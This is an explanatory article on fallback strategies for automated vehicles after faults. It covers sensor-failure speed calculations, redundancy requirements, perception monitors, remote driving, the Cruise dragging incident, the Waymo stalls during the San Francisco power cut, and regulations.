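The car first has to detect the fault, locate it and measure how bad it is. A dead sensor is easy to detect because its data stop arriving, but one that a stone has knocked slightly out of line keeps sending plausible data. In their review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that many methods assume the car detects faults instantly. Real faults are often gradual or ambiguous, so a car may respond late or keep switching between its normal and backup modes.

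Next, the car has to determine how fast it can still drive. It must be able to stop within the distance its sensors cover. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the highest speed *v* for a detection range *d* satisfies

0.5*v* + *v*²/10 = *d*

| Detection range | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 150 m | 131 km/h |
| 60 m | 80 km/h |
| 30 m | 54 km/h |

The car must therefore slow from 108 to 80 km/h. The sensor had scanned the next 150 metres just before it failed, so if that stretch was clear, the car has 90 metres to slow down before the remaining sensors have to detect any new obstacle by themselves.

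If the car brakes as soon as a sensor fails, a deceleration of 2.3 m/s² is enough to stop within the stretch of road it has already scanned. If diagnosis takes one second, the car needs 3.4 m/s², and after two seconds it needs 6.8 m/s², which is emergency braking. Slow diagnosis of a sensor fault can therefore endanger the driver behind. The calculation excludes anyone who moves into the scanned stretch after the scan.

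The car can then continue slowly to the next exit, pull over, or stop in its lane. At 80 km/h it can keep up with lorries on many motorways, so continuing is reasonable. If its sensors reached only 30 metres, it would be doing 54 km/h among much faster traffic, and pulling over would be better. Stopping in its lane is a last resort for a car that cannot reach a shoulder.

Lodder and colleagues simulated a car that loses its power steering in a line of three automated cars and either starts braking in its lane at once or moves onto the shoulder before braking. Their controller brakes at no more than 3.5 m/s², so stopping from 30 m/s takes at least 129 metres. Braking in the lane shortens the stretch of shoulder the car needs but forces the vehicle behind to slow down too, so in their design the car leaves the lane first if the shoulder is long enough. They assumed that the car had already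 diagnosed the fault, and its planned path did not adapt to other traffic.

Zheng and colleagues consider a fail-safe plan valid if the car stays safe at every step and, after a finite number of steps, reaches a minimal risk condition and remains there. A plan that ends on the shoulder but cuts across a lorry on the way is invalid because the car does not stay safe throughout. If a car diagnoses its fault only after a collision has become unavoidable, no fallback helps. One remedy is to accept a new driving plan only if the car can still reach a safe stop from it. The published versions of this approach assume that other drivers broadly follow traffic rules, which they may not do around a car that is stopping unexpectedly.

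The review found that researchers mostly design cars to react to internal faults once they appear. To handle uncertain behaviour by other road users, they increasingly design cars to prepare several plans that share the same first few seconds, then commit to one when the situation becomes clear. Cars could prepare for faults in the same way. If a sensor starts to give doubtful readings, the car could move to the lane beside the shoulder before it needs to stop.

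The formal definition covers only what happens until the car stops. Someone still has to check whether the sensor is working again, then restart the car, drive it away or tow it. Until then, the car is an obstacle unless it has left the road.

### The backups each fallback needs

A car that only has to stop after a failure needs fewer backup components than one that has to finish its journey. The table gives rough requirements for a car on a motorway.

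| Fallback | Sensing | Computing | Power | Braking and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to an exit | Backup view ahead and to both sides | Second computer able to do all the driving | Backup for many minutes | Backups good enough for ordinary driving |
| Pull over | Backup view ahead, and beside and behind the car on the shoulder side | Second computer able to plan one manoeuvre | Backup for about a minute | Backups for both |
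| Stop in lane | At minimum, wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors | Simple controller with a stored path | Backup for about 10 seconds | Backup brakes, and enough steering to hold the lane |

Even stopping in lane requires steering. A car braking at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds to stop from 30 m/s, and on a bend it could leave its lane in that time if it cannot steer. Zheng and colleagues cite a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors. With only these sensors, the car can follow a stored path but cannot detect a person who steps into it.

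Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, treat the choice of fallback as part of hardware design. They first reject any design that cannot carry out the fallback after a given fault, then compare the costs of the rest. In their method, a car's remaining ability is limited by its weakest necessary part, so excellent sensors do not compensate for a failed computer. They also check each direction separately, because a car with plenty of sensors may still have none covering the shoulder.

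They tried the method on an invented Level 4 car. Removing parts could save little, while moving sensors or merging functions could save more. The best design cut the modelled lifetime cost by 5.55%. That figure depends on invented costs and capabilities, so it is not an estimate for any real car, but it gives no reason to think many of the backups are waste.

Backups also help less when one fault can disable both a system and its backup. Suppose each of two braking systems fails once in a million hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in a trillion hours. If 1% of failures affect both systems, for instance because they share a software error, the car loses all braking once in 100 million hours, 10,000 times as often. Zheng and colleagues add that the logic for switching between backups can also fail.

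### The Connected Dependability Cage

A backup is of little use if the car cannot detect when it needs one. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting when a car's perception is unreliable, with two on-board monitors and a remote control centre. The system checks whether the car's software has recognised its surroundings correctly, which the monitors of neighbouring vehicles do not do.

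The Function Monitor compares the objects that several AI models detect, where one model might use camera images and another lidar. It considers only objects in a zone around the car, which expands as the car speeds up and shifts as it steers. For each object in the zone, the outputs of a majority of the models must agree. If the outputs differ too much on the object's type, distance or size, the monitor raises an alarm and the system should exclude the model whose output differs from the majority's.

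The Anomaly Monitor checks whether the camera image contains anything unlike the data used to train the models. If it does, the design switches the car to a simpler program without AI, which groups lidar points and matches them to shapes, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The car can then continue with restrictions or stop. If the car cannot resolve the problem, a person at the control centre can change its driving mode, stop it, drive it remotely or send someone to it.

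The researchers tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. In the first test, they attached a poster of a car to a box in the road. The camera model classified it as a truck and the lidar model recognised no vehicle, so the Function Monitor triggered an emergency stop. In the second, a person lay in the car's path. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and stopped the car. After the team retrained the camera model on the recordings, it recognised the person as a pedestrian and the Anomaly Monitor no longer raised an alarm.

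These tests show that both monitors can work on a real car, but not how often they miss a problem or stop the car needlessly. With only two models, there is also no majority when they disagree, so the monitor cannot identify which one is wrong. The retrained model recognised a person in the same scene, which is weak evidence that it would recognise someone lying on another road. Most importantly for fallback, Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the automatic switch to the simpler program. Both alarms stopped the car, which is much harder to justify on a motorway than in a car park.

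### Remote advice and remote driving

When the agent in Michigan told a Waymo car that a school bus was not signalling, the agent was giving remote assistance, in which the car's own software still drives. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. A slow connection can make remote driving impossible, whereas it only delays the advice given in remote assistance.

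Brettin and colleagues examine what happens when an automated car loses its connection to a remote driver. In their example, the car reaches roadworks that its software cannot handle, and a remote driver guides it through. If the connection drops halfway, the remote driver can no longer control the car, and its software was not designed for these conditions, so neither can be relied on to stop it safely. The car might hit a worker or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

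A second mobile network makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, because the company does not control the masts or how many people use them. The researchers therefore propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the link, using a separate system built for that purpose. In the roadworks, this system would have to find a safe place to stop from any point along the route, but would not have to complete the route.

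This rule is better than requiring a strong signal because it covers the moment when the signal disappears, but it could rule out some of the places where remote driving would be most useful. The proposal is a design concept illustrated with an example, and no road tests support it yet.

Braking in a straight line is not enough to satisfy the rule. Several members of the team had earlier simulated a remotely driven car braking this way on a city street with another vehicle behind it, and judged it unsafe under their assumptions. The British standard BSI Flex 1886 also describes such a stop as unlikely to be low-risk in many situations, and requires remotely operated vehicles to have enough automation on board to stop safely if the link fails. Germany's new regulation on remote driving also requires a minimal risk manoeuvre, but does not specify in detail how it should work.

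Remote assistance has fewer technical demands, but companies vary widely in their policies for it and in the qualifications they require of staff. US senator Edward Markey found this when he questioned the companies, and in March 2026 he urged NHTSA to investigate (Markey, 2026).

### When stopping is dangerous

A driver who comes upon a halted car at 30 m/s, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs

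30 × 1.5 + 30²/(2 × 6) = 120 m

to stop. A driver who reacts 3 seconds later needs 210 metres. If that driver could see the halted car from only 120 metres away, they would hit it at full speed, because they would cover 135 metres before touching the brake. Hazard lights help, but the danger lasts as long as the car stays there, and every new arrival has to notice it.

Pulling over can be worse than staying stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

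The car's software had misclassified the impact as a side-on collision, so the car carried out its programmed fallback of moving out of traffic. Nothing had broken, and the fallback would have been sensible after a scrape. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they responded after a collision. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

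A car that may have hit a person should stay where it is until someone has checked underneath. It may block the road, but the risk to other traffic is less certain than the harm to a person trapped under a moving car.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that they could proceed, and waited for the answer. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission this timeline.

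| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 noon | Traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts bringing some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park cars or return them to depots |
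| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

A small excess of requests can cause long delays. If agents can answer 80 requests a minute and cars send 100, 600 requests are waiting after half an hour, and the next car to send one will wait seven and a half minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo has not said how many agents it had for each car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also affected mobile networks, but Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests.

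Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, so many cars must have stopped more than once. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which appears to count stops as cars.

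It is still unclear how long the cars blocked the road. Waymo's figures show only that each stop lasted at least two minutes, and at a city hearing in March 2026 its representatives would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. But SFCTA reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The cars also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that some cars may have to move before others can. Helping each car separately may not clear such a jam, because one agent can't tell a car that its way is clear until another agent has moved the car in front.

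Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there request confirmation less often. This addresses the cause directly, but it means the cars proceed without confirmation more often at junctions where a mistake could cause a crash. It also deals with only one kind of emergency. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

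### Blocked roads in 2026

Cars got stuck again on 4 July 2026, when heavy traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymos in San Francisco's Presidio district. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Human drivers were stuck in the same jam, but an empty car with a flat battery has no one to push it aside or explain the problem.

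That month NHTSA wrote to developers about what it called a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, citing multiple cases in which cars drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. The published account gives no rate, so it does not show whether the problem is growing faster than the fleets. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports that a San Francisco supervisor has proposed fining companies whose cars get in the way.

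Fines would give companies a reason to pay for faster rescue of stopped cars. The fines should depend on how long a car blocks the crew, because a penalty for every stop could encourage companies to make their cars less likely to stop.

### What rules require of a fallback

UN Regulation No. 157 specifies the fallback for Level 3 cars in the most detail. If the driver ignores a takeover request, the car must brake to a halt with its hazard lights on. The original version required the car to stop in its lane, but a later amendment allows it to change lanes as it stops.

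The broader UN regulation adopted in June 2026, which will be No. 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), also covers driverless cars but is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect in January for those that do not object. Negotiators were still amending its fallback requirements in the final version that June.

The forum also adopted a companion text, a global technical regulation. China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed it together, according to Xinhua. Countries have to write the regulation into their own law before it binds anyone. It requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and present a documented case that the system can do all the driving safely. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the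 manufacturer must also keep monitoring its vehicles after they go on sale.

A documented safety case suits fallbacks better than a fixed list of manoeuvres, because the right place to stop depends on the road and the fault. But the company preparing it may not think of the situation that matters. A company that considered one car at a dark traffic signal could easily have missed the possibility of hundreds of cars sending requests for help at once.

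Germany's law on driverless vehicles requires a car to enter a minimal risk condition if it loses its link to the person who supervises it. This keeps a car from driving on when nobody can reach it, but a failure of the mobile network could then stop every such car in a city. The United States has no federal standard for fallbacks, although NHTSA says it has begun work on safety standards for automated vehicles. California requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without help, but Waymo normally treats its figures as confidential. It voluntarily released its figures for the power cut, but told the commission that the event raised no safety issue for new rules to address. That claim is hard to accept given the 40-minute ambulance delay.

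### Full redundancy or fewer roads

Companies can pay for backups that let a car keep driving after almost any fault, or they can limit the car to roads where stopping is fairly safe. As with Level 3 cars, stopping is less dangerous in slow traffic, so a city robotaxi can use a simpler fallback than a car on a motorway.

Restricting which roads a car can use is cheaper and can take effect overnight, as when Waymo took its cars off freeways. A robotaxi company loses some trips, but the restriction can make a privately owned car hard to sell, as the makers of Level 3 cars discovered. Every driverless car still needs a second way to brake and steer, because a car with no backup brakes is dangerous even on a quiet street. Spare sensors and computers that let the car finish its journey are easier to leave out if it drives in a smaller area.

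Neither approach would have prevented the jams of December 2025, when the cars' hardware was working and speeds were low, but Waymo had too few people to answer the cars' requests for help. If all 829 cars had sent one request at the same moment and each answer had taken 30 seconds, Waymo would have needed about 207 agents to answer them all within two minutes. A regulator could reasonably limit a fleet to the number of cars that its operator can show it is able to help, or remove from the road, at once.
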